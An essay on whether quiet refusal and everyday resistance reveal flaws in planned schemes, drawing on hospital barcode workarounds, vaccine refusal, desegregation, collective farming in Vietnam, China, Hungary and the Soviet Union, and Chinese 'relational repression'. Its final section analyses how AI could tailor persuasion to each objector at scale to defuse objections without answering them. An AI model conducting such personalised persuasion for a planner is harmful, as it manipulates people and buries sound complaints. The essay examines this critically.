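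The workarounds didn't mean that the scanners were useless. Over one year at four of the hospitals, 23,828 alerts about mismatches apparently led staff to change what they were doing, for example by finding the right drug or patient. That was nearly four alerts for every 1,000 scans or administrations. Some workarounds came from too much trust in the system, as when nurses relied on its alarms and stopped checking the drug's name by eye. The study didn't measure harm to patients, and it described workarounds as potentially beneficial, neutral or dangerous.

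The computer records also show that a count of refusals may explain little. In one month at the four hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3 percent of the medications they recorded, and each time they had to give a reason. In 24,620 of the 31,772 medication overrides that the researchers could classify, nurses reported only that the barcode would not scan, without specifying whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault. To find out more, the researchers had to watch nurses at work and talk to them.

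They could do this because staff often reported the workarounds and hospital committees routinely discussed them. A nurse who says that her battery keeps dying is much safer than a peasant who hides grain, and the hospital hears her reason for refusing. The manufacturers changed some of their hardware and software in response to the findings.

Later research uses workarounds in a similar way. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* treats identifying them as essential to designing software that fits nurses' work. It draws on disguised observation at four Dutch hospitals from 2014 to 2016, which avoids a weakness in the American study, where the nurses knew researchers were watching. Hospitals may take many years to fix the problems that workarounds reveal. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*,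 a review of qualitative studies, still found that a poor fit between the technology and clinical work could easily undermine its benefits.

### Parents who refuse vaccines

Parents who refuse vaccines also care about the aim, since they want healthy children, but they can't observe the results as easily as a nurse can. A nurse knows at once that a barcode won't scan. A parent can't see the case of measles that a vaccine prevented, and can't easily tell whether a vaccine caused an illness that followed it, because young children are often ill anyway.

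Britain had something close to the invented rumour. In 1998, *The Lancet* published a study of twelve children by the doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues, which suggested a possible link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies later found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. In the meantime, the share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine fell to about 80 percent. The signs of autism often become noticeable at around the age when children get the vaccine, so some parents believed they had seen the link themselves. Many thousands of families refused, but insofar as they refused because of the same claim, their refusals were little better as evidence than the twelve cases behind it.

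Vaccines can be dangerous. In 1955, the American company Cutter Laboratories released batches of polio vaccine that contained live virus and paralysed many people. Health officials discovered the problem within weeks by tracing cases of paralysis back to the manufacturer. They did not need a wave of refusals to find it, which would not have shown which batches were at fault anyway.

Refusal is better evidence about other parts of a vaccination campaign. A mother who misses an appointment because the clinic is two hours away may be counted with those who think the vaccine is harmful, but her absence shows a burden that officials could reduce. Refusal can also show distrust that the authorities have earned. From 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, to study the disease. People who later refused the Service's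 advice had learned something true about its conduct, even if the vaccine it offered was safe.

Vaccinating a child also protects other people, so a family that refuses still gets much of the protection if most others vaccinate. A parent may therefore refuse for her own child but want everyone else to comply, which makes refusal weak evidence that people reject the aim of preventing the disease.

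### People who stand to lose an advantage

White Americans' resistance to school desegregation is a harder case, because it was widespread, determined and long-lasting. After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools in 1954, southern officials delayed, and many white families moved away or chose private schools. Prince Edward County in Virginia closed its public schools from 1959 to 1964 rather than desegregate them. White children could attend a private academy, but many of the county's Black children had no formal schooling for years.

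People who benefit from an arrangement have the most reason to resist a reform that would really end it, so the amount of refusal here is not strong evidence against desegregation. New Kent County, also in Virginia, adopted a "freedom of choice" plan that let families pick their school. After three years, no white child had chosen the Black school and 85 percent of Black children still attended it. White families had little reason to resist a plan that changed so little. Court orders to mix pupils on a large scale, as in Boston in 1974, met much fiercer opposition.

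In such a case the likelihood ratio can fall below 1. Suppose 40 percent of white families would refuse a plan that worked, and only 10 percent would refuse one that failed. The ratio for failure would be one quarter. If the planner first put the chance of failure at 20 percent, one refusal would *lower* that estimate to about 6 percent.

The resistance was accurate evidence that many white families rejected the aim of desegregation. Their rejection would mean the scheme was wrong only if it needed their acceptance, but it was meant to stop them from excluding other people's children. Dewey wrote that the person wearing the shoe knows best where it pinches, and here Black children were wearing it. White parents knew what they disliked about the reform, but that gave them no special knowledge of what segregation did to Black pupils.

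Black families and teachers objected for different reasons. Districts often closed Black schools when they merged them with white ones, and many Black teachers and principals lost their jobs. These objections were good evidence that officials were desegregating schools unfairly. A planner could take them seriously and still conclude that white resistance was no reason to stop.

Landlords who evade land reform are in much the same position as the white families, in that they have more reason to evade a reform that would take their land than one that would leave it alone. When Indian states limited how much land one owner could hold, many landlords registered their surplus in the names of relatives or fictitious people. This was strong evidence that the limit wasn't working, and it showed officials which gap to close, but it was no evidence that the limit was a bad idea.

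A landlord can also be right when he objects that dividing his estate will ruin an irrigation system, which he may know better than anyone. His refusal adds almost nothing to the evidence, since he would have refused in any case, but officials can check his claim by inspecting the canals.

### What a planner needs to know about the refusers

The same 300 refusals could be strong evidence that a scheme is wrong, no evidence either way, or evidence that it is working. A planner must find out different things depending on which error he is worried about.

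| Possible error | What he must know about the people who refuse |
|---|---|
| The scheme fails by its own aim | What they can observe that he can't; whether they would gain or lose if it succeeded; how many of them judged for themselves |
| It burdens some people unfairly | What it costs them compared with others; whether they are losing a fair share or an unfair advantage; who is too frightened to refuse |
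| People don't accept its aim | Whether they reject the aim or only their own part in it; whether the scheme needs their consent |

By these tests, the premise that refusal carries information about a scheme's flaws holds for only some people and some flaws. The premise is most plausible for people like the nurses and the Shire Valley farmers, who knew the work firsthand and would have benefited if the scheme had done what its designers promised.

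To interpret a refusal, a planner has to know who refused, what they had seen and why they objected, but people who resist quietly try to hide these things from him. The Shire Valley farmers' resistance was good evidence about the ridges, but an official who thought the farmers lazy or backward would have had no reason to treat it as evidence.

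## Whether resistance corrected planned schemes in the past

If enough farmers refuse to follow a scheme, an official may have to give it up without learning anything from their refusal. So the second premise, that refusal led planners to correct their schemes, could be true even if the planners never understood what was wrong.

### Three routes to correction

Refusal can lead to correction in three ways:

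- Planners treat it as information. They suspect a flaw, find out what it is and fix it.
- It raises the cost of the scheme, in food, money or political support, until planners give the scheme up.
- People build a working alternative. They quietly do things their own way, and the state later makes this legal.

The makers of the hospital barcode scanners responded to information when they changed equipment that nurses had been working around. Resistance can also work through cost, by making a scheme too expensive to continue, even if no one asks why people resist. This effect depends on how many people refuse and how much the planner needs them, so it can also defeat a good scheme. For example, landlords who evade a land reform may make it too expensive to enforce, however fair it is.

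A working alternative gives planners a result to compare with their own. An official who sees a weedy communal field knows only that people have neglected it. If the same families grow three times as much rice on land they farm themselves, he also knows how to get more rice.

The routes often overlap, but timing helps to tell them apart. Planners who learn from refusal are likely to change course fairly early, while they still have the food and money to continue, whereas those who respond only to material losses are likely to hold on until the food or money runs out.

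Collective farming is a good test. Several communist states made families pool their land and work it together under managers who answered to the party. Most villagers could not safely object in public, many resisted quietly, and some of these states later returned to family farming.

### Collective farms in northern Vietnam

The best-known case is in Vietnam. *The Power of Everyday Politics*, by the political scientist Benedict Kerkvliet (2005), traces collective farming in the north from the late 1950s to its end in the 1980s, using the national archives and research in Red River Delta villages. The government gave land to poor peasants in the mid-1950s and began to collectivize it almost immediately, as Kerkvliet observed in an earlier article, *Village-State Relations in Vietnam* (1995).

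Members of a collective earned work-points for each task. After the harvest, the collective met its obligations to the state and divided much of what was left according to these points. This gave people much more reason to collect points than to grow rice. Suppose 200 families share a harvest equally and one family's extra care adds 100 kilograms to it. That family gets half a kilogram of the extra rice, but it would keep all 100 kilograms if it put the same effort into its own garden plot.

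*Vietnam's Post-1975 Agrarian Reforms* (Dang, 2018) summarizes Kerkvliet's findings that villagers responded by doing as little as they could for each work point, taking the collective's supplies when they had the chance, and saving their effort for their household plots. Kerkvliet calls this everyday politics, a broader term than Scott's everyday resistance because it also covers quiet acts that support or modify the rules. Many villagers were just trying to feed their families. They acted separately, but in so many places at once that the collectives suffered badly. Between 1974 and 1980, rice production in the north fell by 20 percent, and the supply of staple food per person fell from 276 to 215 kilograms a year.

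Party leaders had known of an alternative for years. In 1966, Kim Ngọc, the party secretary of Vĩnh Phúc province, let collectives make contracts with individual households. National leaders condemned the practice in 1968 and stopped it because they saw it as a step back towards private farming, which they were trying to abolish.

### The same model in the south

After winning the war in 1975, the party took collective farming to the south, despite its disappointing record in the north. Dang studied two provinces, interviewing more than 100 villagers in each, mostly in 2005, and reading the local party newspapers. The villagers were recalling events from about twenty years earlier, but the newspapers had reported many of the same problems at the time.

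In Quảng Nam-Đà Nẵng, on the central coast, war had left most families poor and the party had many loyal local officials. Villagers joined the collectives quickly and then worked badly. One villager wrote to the newspaper in 1981 that people used to plough one line and skip the next, and dropped much of the manure on the way to the fields.

In An Giang, in the Mekong Delta, many farmers owned machinery and grew rice to sell, and they had more to lose. Some stayed out of the collectives. Others joined but sent their children to do the work while the adults earned money elsewhere. By the end of 1980, the authorities had brought only 8 percent of the delta's peasant households into collective farming. The collectives' results gave other farmers little reason to join. At the Tây Huề collective, the winter–spring harvest of 1979–80 was about 1.5 tonnes of rice per hectare, compared with 4 to 5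 tonnes under individual farming. Losses and theft by officials took half of the collective's harvest.

Leaders could see that people were working badly, and they called it "negativism". From 1979 to 1981, they repeatedly issued directives telling local authorities to strengthen the collectives and crack down on theft, laziness and embezzlement. The campaigns had modest effects, and some of the problems soon returned. Planners who blame the people for a failing scheme can see plenty of evidence of refusal without ever doubting the scheme.

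### The reforms of 1981 and 1988

By then, collective farming was failing to meet the country's food needs. Vietnam reached only 68.5 percent of its target for staple food under the 1976–80 plan, and its food imports rose from 1.2 million tonnes in 1976 to 2.2 million in 1979. It was also fighting in Cambodia and had come into armed conflict with China. Meanwhile, many collectives were making secret contracts, called *khoán chui* (hidden contracts), with households.

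In January 1981, the party approved much of this practice in Directive 100. A household received several fields and a quota for each, often 10 to 15 percent above the average harvest of the previous three to five years. It planted, tended and harvested the crop, and kept whatever it grew beyond the quota. The collective still owned the land and handled jobs such as irrigation and pest control. The Politburo, the party's highest body, had not fully agreed on the change, so the party's Secretariat issued the directive.

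Staple food production in the north averaged 24 percent more in 1981 and 1982 than in 1980, according to figures that Dang takes from Kerkvliet. At Tam Ngọc, a collective on the central coast, the rice yield rose from 1.1 tonnes per hectare in one spring–summer season to 2 tonnes in the next. Leaders now had good evidence that households worked harder when they could keep the surplus.

However, they concluded that contracts would strengthen the collectives, and they used contracts to finish collectivization in the south. Contracts made people less opposed to joining. In An Giang, the share of farmland under collective organization rose from less than 10 percent at the end of 1981 to 80 percent by May 1985. A former local official told Dang that the contracts had saved some production units, the smaller collectives common in the delta, from collapse.

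This episode resembles what the argument about AI predicts. The contracts partly corrected the flaw, but they also reduced resistance enough for officials to extend a system that was still failing.

The improvement did not last. Fertilizer and fuel arrived late, and local officials stole supplies and sold them. A kilogram of urea fertilizer cost one kilogram of rice in 1975 and four by 1985. In the summer–autumn season of 1987, an average production unit in An Giang harvested 123,500 kilograms of rice and had 25,890 left for its members after expenses, or about 30 kilograms each.

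Villagers ran up debts, refused to pay them and handed back land. In the 21 provinces from Bình Trị Thiên northward, nearly 40 percent of rural people suffered severe hunger between harvests in 1987. By September 1987, more than 70 percent of Vietnam's collectives were using arrangements other than the official contract. In April 1988, the Politburo accepted these arrangements in Resolution 10, which let households use land for fifteen years and fixed their quotas for five years. Party leaders still did not intend to dismantle the collectives, but farmers no longer needed them. By the early 1990s, collectives were closing or turning into farm-service organizations.

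### Other explanations for Vietnam's reversal

In Kerkvliet's account, villagers began decollectivization and national policy followed. Vu (2006), reviewing the book, found this account persuasive. There are at least three other explanations for decollectivization.

One explanation is that family farming returned because of *Đổi Mới*, the market reforms that the party adopted in December 1986. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Directive 100 came almost six years earlier and hidden contracts came before that. But the reforms probably hastened the end of collective farming. In An Giang, people used the new freedom to petition for their old land, journalists exposed officials who had stolen from collectives, and a legal private market gave farmers better options than working for the collective.

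Another possibility is that Vietnam copied China, which began its rural reforms in 1978. Vietnam's leaders could have known about them by 1981. But Kim Ngọc had tried household contracts in 1966, so the idea did not have to come from China, and the two countries had fought a border war in 1979. China's success may still have reassured some Vietnamese leaders later in the 1980s.

The collectives might have failed even if everyone had worked willingly, and this alternative is the hardest to rule out. The state paid little for rice and supplied too little fertilizer, and heavy floods hit the delta in 1978. Dang also gives much of the blame to local officials, who embezzled to exploit the system rather than to resist it. Villagers' refusal is difficult to separate from these causes because each made the others worse. In one An Giang production unit, the value of a day's work fell to 0.7 kilograms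 of rice after floods in late 1980. Members who then stopped turning up were refusing the scheme, but they were also looking for better pay.

Raymond, Selden and Zhou (2000), in *The Power of the Strong*, give a more qualified version of Kerkvliet's argument. Comparing Vietnam with China, they conclude that rural resistance eventually made collective farming too great an economic and political burden for both states. But they add that villagers helped to end it "under politically fortuitous conditions", and they think everyday resistance can bring far-reaching change if it divides the rulers. The Politburo's disagreement over household contracts fits this well. They also warn that villagers in neither country had turned their influence into a lasting say in decisions.

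### China before 1978

Scott describes a similar case in China, drawing on research by the political scientist Daniel Kelliher. The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of 1958 to 1960 to industrialize rapidly and merge farms into huge communes, led to a famine. Afterward, peasants tried to keep grain from the state by under-reporting their land and harvests, exaggerating losses to theft and spoilage, and taking time from collective work for their own. Local officials often helped. A former team leader who had left China explained to an interviewer in Hong Kong that an honest report to the brigade above would bring an order to hand over more grain each year.

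Scott writes that by 1978 the state and the villages had reached a stalemate. Yields were growing slowly, the population was rising, and the state could not take more grain for industry without risking serious disorder. He argues that many of the reforms that followed merely legalized what peasants and local officials had already been doing.

The history of household contracts in Anhui province supports him. In late 1978, eighteen families in the village of Xiaogang secretly agreed to divide their collective's land. When the party launched its reforms that December, it still prohibited contracts with individual households. Provincial leaders tolerated the contracts anyway, harvests improved, and within about four years the national leadership had endorsed them.

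Yet Anhui had done something similar in 1961. With people still starving, its leaders let households farm contracted plots, and production began to recover. Mao had the practice stopped in 1962. China's rulers had seen a working alternative some sixteen years before they began to accept it. The changes in between included the growing damage done by the old system and Mao's death in 1976.

### Hungary up to 1954

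Hungary's communist government made peasants deliver fixed amounts of produce at prices it set. *Communist Agricultural Policy and the First Wave of Collectivisation in Hungary* (Hungarian Review, 2019) explains that peasant families produced mainly for themselves, which left them independent of the new state. The party saw this independence as a threat, and it needed the peasants' food and labour for forced industrialization. Peasants who hid food were therefore resisting both the scheme's purpose and its burden, and their evasion was little evidence of whether the scheme could build factories.

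Scott relies on István Rév's article *The Advantages of Being Atomized* (1987) for his account of what the peasants did. Besides making farmland disappear from the records, they hid sheep in wells, slaughtered pigs at night and kept chickens under the bed. They forged birth certificates to make more people appear over 65, since older people had lower quotas. Local officials went along with much of this because a lower quota was easier to meet.

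As punishment, the state had sent more than 20 percent of the village population to prisons and internment camps by 1953, according to Rév's figures. Even so, 1954 was the worst year for procurement, and the state seemed to have no way of extracting more. Scott follows Rév in concluding that peasant resistance was the main cause of the liberalization after 1954.

That conclusion may give the peasants too much credit. Stalin died in March 1953, and a few months later the new leaders in Moscow told Hungary's government to change course. Its new prime minister, Imre Nagy, reduced compulsory deliveries and let people leave the collectives before the bad procurement year of 1954. The government removed him in 1955, and only the uprising of 1956 ended compulsory deliveries. By then people were demanding this openly. In a thesis at Central European University, David Essig quotes an interviewee who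 listed "Abolish crop deliveries!" among the peasants' slogans.

Resistance by Hungary's peasants probably helped to make collective farming milder, but it did not end it. The government brought most peasants into collectives from 1959 to 1961, and later allowed more private production and paid better prices.

In Hungary, China and Vietnam, a major change of policy came within a few years of a powerful leader's death. Lê Duẩn, who had shaped Vietnam's economic model since 1960, died in July 1986, five months before the party adopted its market reforms. Resistance may have made each successor glad to drop the scheme he inherited, but resisters could not control when he took power.

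### The Soviet Union in 1921 and 1929

The Soviet government faced two similar crises over grain and responded in opposite ways. In 1921, Lenin's government stopped seizing peasants' surplus grain and allowed private trade after peasants had fought it to a costly standstill. By 1929, peasants were again keeping food from the state by hiding it, selling it privately or destroying it, and Stalin decided to collectivize agriculture completely.

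The authorities sent party members from the cities to take charge, deported or executed people who resisted, and took grain even where this left people nothing to eat. In March 1930, after a wave of riots, Stalin blamed local officials for going too far, and millions of families left the collectives. The campaign resumed later that year. Scott, writing in 1989, gives ten million as a conservative estimate of deaths from the deportations, executions and famine that followed. Most later estimates put deaths from the 1932–33 famine alone at between five and nine million.

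Stalin knew about the quiet resistance. When the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to him about the brutality and the coming famine, Stalin replied that the grain growers' sabotage was "quiet and outwardly harmless". He took their refusal as a sign of disloyalty, and on that view, finding no grain in a village was a reason to search harder.

The losses caused by refusal did not stop Stalin either. Collectivization ruined production but gave the state control of a larger share of it, which served his purposes. One official said of the peasants that it had taken a famine "to show them who is master here". Refusal can force a correction through the losses it causes only if the people in charge care about those losses, and Stalin gave little weight to peasants' lives.

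Soviet farm workers resisted for decades. They worked slowly for the collective, concealed produce and put their effort into small private plots. These plots were a concession of sorts and helped families survive, but Scott thinks the extra work brought them almost no return. He concludes that people in their position could withhold their effort but could not by themselves force the state to reorganize agriculture.

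### False reports and the Great Leap Forward

Evasion can also make planners' information worse. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials were under heavy pressure to report record harvests, and many invented them. At the end of 1958, the government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, which it later revised to about 200 million.

Inflated harvest reports could starve a village because the state based its demands on them. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes of grain, needs 65 for food and seed, and must give the state 30 percent of the reported harvest. If officials report the harvest accurately, 70 tonnes remain. If they report 180 tonnes, the state takes 54 and only 46 remain. In 1959, the state took about 40 percent of the country's actual grain harvest, up from about a quarter in 1957, although it later sold some of the grain back to the countryside.

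The officials who invented harvests only appeared to obey, but their false reports protected the scheme by making the communes look like a great success to leaders. Amartya Sen cited this famine in arguing that a free press helps prevent famines. He wrote that as the famine neared its peak, China's authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. In 1962, Mao himself told party officials that without democracy, leaders could not know what was happening below them.

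Peasants' concealment made real shortages harder to recognize, because a starving village and a village hiding grain both deliver too little. Some villages were hiding grain, so when deliveries fell short in early 1959, officials could blame concealment, and Mao accepted reports that the grain was there. Local authorities searched homes and punished people for hiding food that in many cases did not exist.

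Scott's figure of 10 to 20 million deaths in this famine comes from estimates made in the 1980s. Later estimates range from about 15 million to 45 million. According to Scott, local officials under-reported harvests afterward because of what they had learned from complying with planned targets. Under-reporting protected villages from excessive demands, but the government, which had previously believed inflated harvest figures, now received figures that were too low.

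Vietnam had a less deadly version of the same problem. In mid-1981, only 40 percent of An Giang province's production units and collectives were farming collectively. When the province declared its basic collectivization complete in 1985, many of its collectives existed mainly on paper, so anyone relying on the official count would have thought the scheme was succeeding.

Rice production in the Mekong Delta rose from about 3.6 million tonnes in 1978 to 4.8 million in 1980, while the party was pushing collectivization. According to the researcher Nguyễn Sinh Cúc, cited by Dang, production rose largely because many production units collapsed and their land and people returned to family farming. A planner who saw only the totals could have credited the collectives for the increase.

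### How far these cases support the premise

Vietnam and China are the strongest evidence that everyday resistance can correct a planned scheme, but scholars chose to study them partly because collective farming had ended there. If we look only at schemes that ended, we may conclude that the foot-dragging before the end caused it. Soviet farm workers dragged their feet too, but their collectives lasted about sixty years. In Tanzania, quiet resistance to villagization led to compulsion. These four cases don't give a reliable estimate of how often resistance works.

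The timing suggests that planners usually changed course more because of losses than because of what resistance taught them. Leaders in both Vietnam and China knew that households could farm successfully under contract, but stopped them from doing so and accepted the practice only after many more years of poor harvests. Planners trying to learn from refusal would have investigated those early experiments instead of ending them.

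Information did matter once bad harvests had made Vietnam's leaders willing to consider a change. The harvests alone did not show them what to change. They could have tightened discipline again, as they had before, or spent more on machinery. But local officials had already seen hidden contracts work. This may be the most useful kind of refusal, because people test a different plan instead of only obstructing the official one.

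Everyday resistance was also a slow and dangerous way to correct a mistake. Villagers endured years of hunger, and in China and the Soviet Union millions died before any lasting reform, or without one. A government that listened to open complaints might have avoided much of this, so everyday resistance is a worse way to correct mistakes than open objection in a society where people can object safely, but most of these villagers did not have that choice.

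The premise therefore holds in a limited form. Everyday resistance sometimes helped end flawed schemes, mainly because rulers needed the people who refused to cooperate and eventually became unwilling to accept the consequences of forcing them. Vietnam's government, for example, relied on villagers to grow rice.

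## What it means to defuse an objection person by person

When Vietnamese villagers worked badly on collective farms, the party tried to discipline them and eventually changed the rules. A planner with persuasive AI might instead leave the farms as they were and try to talk each villager out of objecting.

### Answering, accommodating and defusing

There are three ways in which a planner can bring an objection to an end:

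- He *answers* it by giving true and relevant reasons that show it to be mistaken.
- He *accommodates* it by changing the scheme because of it, either for one person or for everyone.
- He *defuses* it by ending the person's opposition without answering or accommodating the objection.

Suppose a city wants to demolish an old housing block and move its 400 households to a new estate. One tenant, a hospital cleaner, refuses because the new flat is too far from her work. Her shift starts at 5:30 a.m. and, as she reads the timetable, the first bus from the estate reaches the hospital at 6:10.

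If she has overlooked a night bus that arrives at 5:15, an adviser can answer her by pointing it out. He hasn't answered her if he tells her about a bus that doesn't exist, even if he believes it does.

Now suppose she has read the timetable correctly. The city can accommodate her by starting an earlier bus. Or it can send an adviser every evening to praise the new kitchen and mention that her sister would live closer and that most of the neighbours have signed, until she signs too. Everything the adviser says may be true, but this defuses her objection without getting her to work on time.

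Defusing an objection doesn't always wrong the person who made it. The tenant might think it over and decide that a warm, dry flat is worth finding another job for. That would be a sensible choice, and her own, but people on early shifts still couldn't live on the estate and keep their jobs. The city has defused an objection if the person has stopped objecting even though her reason wasn't false and the scheme hasn't changed.

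### The private exception

The city might instead quietly offer her one of its few flats near the hospital. By the definition above, this accommodates her objection, and she gets what she asked for. But suppose 40 of the 400 households include someone on an early shift, and only ten of those 40 households complain. If the city finds nearer flats for those ten, the complaints will stop and the other 30 households will move to an estate from which they can't reach work on time. Those 30 are no better off than if the city had defused all ten objections.

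If the cleaner were the only tenant with an early shift, a nearer flat would solve the problem, and a new bus would be a waste of money. So whether an exception repairs the scheme depends on how many other people have the same problem, which the city can't learn from her satisfaction.

Private offers can also keep opponents apart. *Preventing Protest One Person at a Time* (O'Brien and Deng, 2017) describes how Chinese officials tried to prevent alliances among people facing eviction by negotiating with them separately and offering them good terms that they had to accept quickly. A planner with this aim will make his best offers to the people most able to organize their neighbours.

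### Propaganda, coercion and nudges

Mass propaganda gives everyone the same message. A poster about low rents does not address the cleaner's journey to work, and tenants who find it unconvincing can discuss it with neighbours who have seen it too. An adviser who talks to each tenant alone can tell one about the kitchen and another about the school, and neither will know what the other heard.

Coercion changes what people do but usually leaves their objections in place. A tenant who signs because the city threatened her may still complain to her sister, and complaints like this make up what Scott called the hidden transcript. If an adviser has defused her objection, she may have nothing to complain about even in private.

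A nudge, in the sense popularised by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, arranges people's choices so that their behaviour changes predictably, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the economic incentives. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit in front of the cake is nudging customers. The city could nudge its tenants by enrolling every household in the move unless it returned a form. Some tenants who disliked the plan would never return the form, but they would still dislike the plan.

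The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, describes a kind of nudge that continually adjusts to each person. She compares a speed hump, which slows an ambulance as well as a speeding car, with Google Maps, which suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, works out another from the driver's new position. Such a system uses data in three ways. It changes what each person sees in response to that person's behavior, it sends data back to the designer, who can store it and use it for other purposes, and it adjusts each person's choices based on trends across the population.

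Google Maps users choose their own destination, but in the rehousing case the city has chosen it, and the software looks for a way to get each tenant there. If the cleaner ignores a message about the kitchen, the software sends her one about her sister. It uses her refusal as information about her when picking the next message, and nobody checks the bus timetable to see whether her objection is right.

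Yeung was writing about systems such as search engines and news feeds, which influence people through what they display most prominently. An AI system that holds a conversation can also ask the tenant why she is refusing, and then tailor its persuasion to that reason.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Defusing an objection is not necessarily manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, in which an AI system gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. In the paper's terms, a system manipulates people when it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage their ability to decide for themselves. For example, an adviser who invents a shortage of flats to hurry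 the cleaner is manipulating her.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish between harm from the process of persuasion and harm from its outcome. Manipulation harms people through the process, even if the result is good for them. Rational persuasion doesn't, but it can still have a bad outcome. For example, someone may give good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

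Defusing an objection can be manipulation, but it can also be rational persuasion, as answering one always is. An adviser who truthfully tells the cleaner how warm the flats are gives her a good reason to move but does nothing about the bus. A ban on manipulation would therefore still allow a great deal of defusing, even if everyone obeyed it.

Banning personalization wouldn't help much either. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in fitting rational arguments to the listener. They point out that someone with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for taking a break that apply to her. But they also warn that personalization can make manipulation more effective, for example by directing frightening messages at anxious people.

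They also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite sound evidence about exercise and shame a client about her body in the same session. The cleaner's conversations with her adviser would be hard to classify for the same reason, and it would be easier to check whether there is an early bus.

### Relatives as persuaders in China

Officials tailored persuasion to individuals long before they could use AI to do it. *Relational Repression in China* (Deng and O'Brien, 2012) explains how Chinese local officials use protesters' relatives, friends and neighbours to talk them out of protesting. Its main case is a 2005 dispute in Huashui, a town in Zhejiang province. Deng interviewed 122 people there two years later, including protest leaders and officials, and obtained the authorities' internal daily reports.

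Farmers in eight villages had complained for four years that a chemical park was damaging their crops and their health. They had twice taken petitions to Beijing. On March 24, villagers put up a tent at the entrance to the park to block its supplies. Officials took the tent down and villagers put up another, and after several rounds of this the county formed a "work team" to persuade them to leave. The team proceeded in four steps:

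1. It listed the protesters and looked for their ties to people who depended on the state, such as officials, teachers and pensioners.
2. It recruited these people, preferring those who were close to a protester and willing to help.
3. It made individual recruits responsible for individual protesters. In one village, 48 team members had 50 activists to win over, and in another, 36 had 22.
4. It threatened recruits who did not try hard enough with suspension, dismissal or prosecution.

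In ten days, the team reportedly held 135 meetings and made more than 4,000 home visits, but the encampment grew. On April 10, at about three in the morning, the county sent over 1,500 officials and police to clear it. More than 100 officials or police officers and more than 200 villagers were injured. The protesters stayed, and the county went back to persuasion with a team of about 200. The villagers let officials remove the tents on May 20, several days after the county promised to close all thirteen factories in the park.

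Persuasion failed partly because the villagers had prepared for it. After an earlier protest in 2001, ten of them had gone to prison, so this time they recruited as many people as they could who had no close relatives working for the state. It also failed because many of the persuaders agreed with the protesters. When an elderly protester told one village official that the old people were doing this for the young, he had no reply and gave up. Other members of the teams sent by the county only pretended to comply, and hid in a pavilion near the village, chatting until the end of the working day.

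Deng and O'Brien conclude that relational repression sometimes works and often fails, though they don't estimate how often. It works best when the state has a strong hold over the persuader and the persuader is close to the protester. It also works better on people with less at stake. A man who sold snacks and lived about five kilometres from the park stopped going to the encampment after one chat with his older brother, a retired official. Protesters from the most polluted villages rarely gave up so easily. The persuasion in Huashui therefore tended to leave the people with the strongest grounds for complaint still protesting, whereas merit-blind persuasion would work about as well on sound objections as on mistaken ones.

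In some other demolition disputes, the pressure came through relatives. In Gongyi county, Henan, a woman afraid of losing her job at a carpet factory knelt and begged her grandmother to agree to the demolition of her home. The grandmother signed in tears. The young woman's job had no bearing on whether the demolition was justified, so her plea could have worked equally well against a good or a bad objection. But this was partly coercion, with the threat directed at a relative. In Jiahe county, Hunan, the authorities suspended more than 160 officials and public employees whose relatives did not cooperate with demolition. The central government urgently banned using relatives this way in evictions, but the practice continued.

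O'Brien and Deng describe a later method that relies on neighbours. In at least ten provinces, residents elected committees to win over the last people who refused to let the authorities redevelop their housing. Work could begin only when every household had agreed. Committee members chose "one tactic for one household", displayed charts of who had signed, and sometimes used gongs and loudspeakers. Early signs suggested this worked quite well. Anyone who saw only the final figure of 100 percent consent would think everybody liked the plan.

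Persuading people to drop an objection can leave the original problem unsolved. In 2009, a team of relatives, friends and respected officials convinced more than 200 villagers from Linxiang county, Hunan, to withdraw a petition. Deng and O'Brien count this as a success for relational repression, but they don't mention what the petition was about or whether anyone dealt with it. In Huashui, the county offered pollution monitoring, a belt of trees, cleaner drinking water and compensation before it agreed to close the park. If the villagers had gone home earlier, the factories might well have stayed open on those terms.

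The conversations in Huashui did help the villagers somewhat. Persuaders who knew them calmed dangerous confrontations, passed on their demands and suggested compromises, so the county heard some of their reasons while it tried to make them stop protesting.

### What AI changes

The most obvious change is in the number of people needed. Huashui needed roughly one persuader for each activist. At that rate, a national scheme with 100,000 objectors would need about 100,000 persuaders, all taken from other work. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, argue that AI could make personal persuasion possible on a large scale with almost none of the people it now requires.

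They also expect AI to be more patient, since it doesn't tire. It can continue a conversation for as long as the other person wants and follow up as often as is most persuasive. It can also draft many replies and choose the one most likely to work, which they compare to having a team of speechwriters.

Human persuaders still have some advantages over AI. Burtell and Woodside point out that AI has no body and no first-hand experience, and that people may distrust the company or government behind it. AI also has no job to lose. The grandmother in Gongyi gave in for her granddaughter's sake, and an AI system begging her to sign could not have appealed to her in the same way. It would have to rely more on information, or on whatever attachment people form to it.

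AI can substitute for some of a relative's knowledge of a person. El-Sayed and colleagues list ways for it to personalize persuasion, such as retaining what users have said and adapting to their views, mood and personality. The Huashui team spent weeks finding out who was related to whom. If the cleaner talked to an AI system every evening, those conversations might reveal her worries without anyone having to ask her sister.

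Human persuaders also sometimes side with the people they are supposed to persuade, and a planner can't count on AI persuaders to do the same. After officials arrived with a plan to calm residents in Huashui, the county asked the head of one village to speak to them. He told the crowd that the factories had done the village great harm, and the officials criticized him for it. An AI adviser doesn't have to live among the villagers afterwards. A developer could train it to refuse some tasks or pass complaints on, but only if someone decided that it should. Without such training, the planner loses a check he may never have wanted, the possibility that his own staff will find the scheme too foul to defend.

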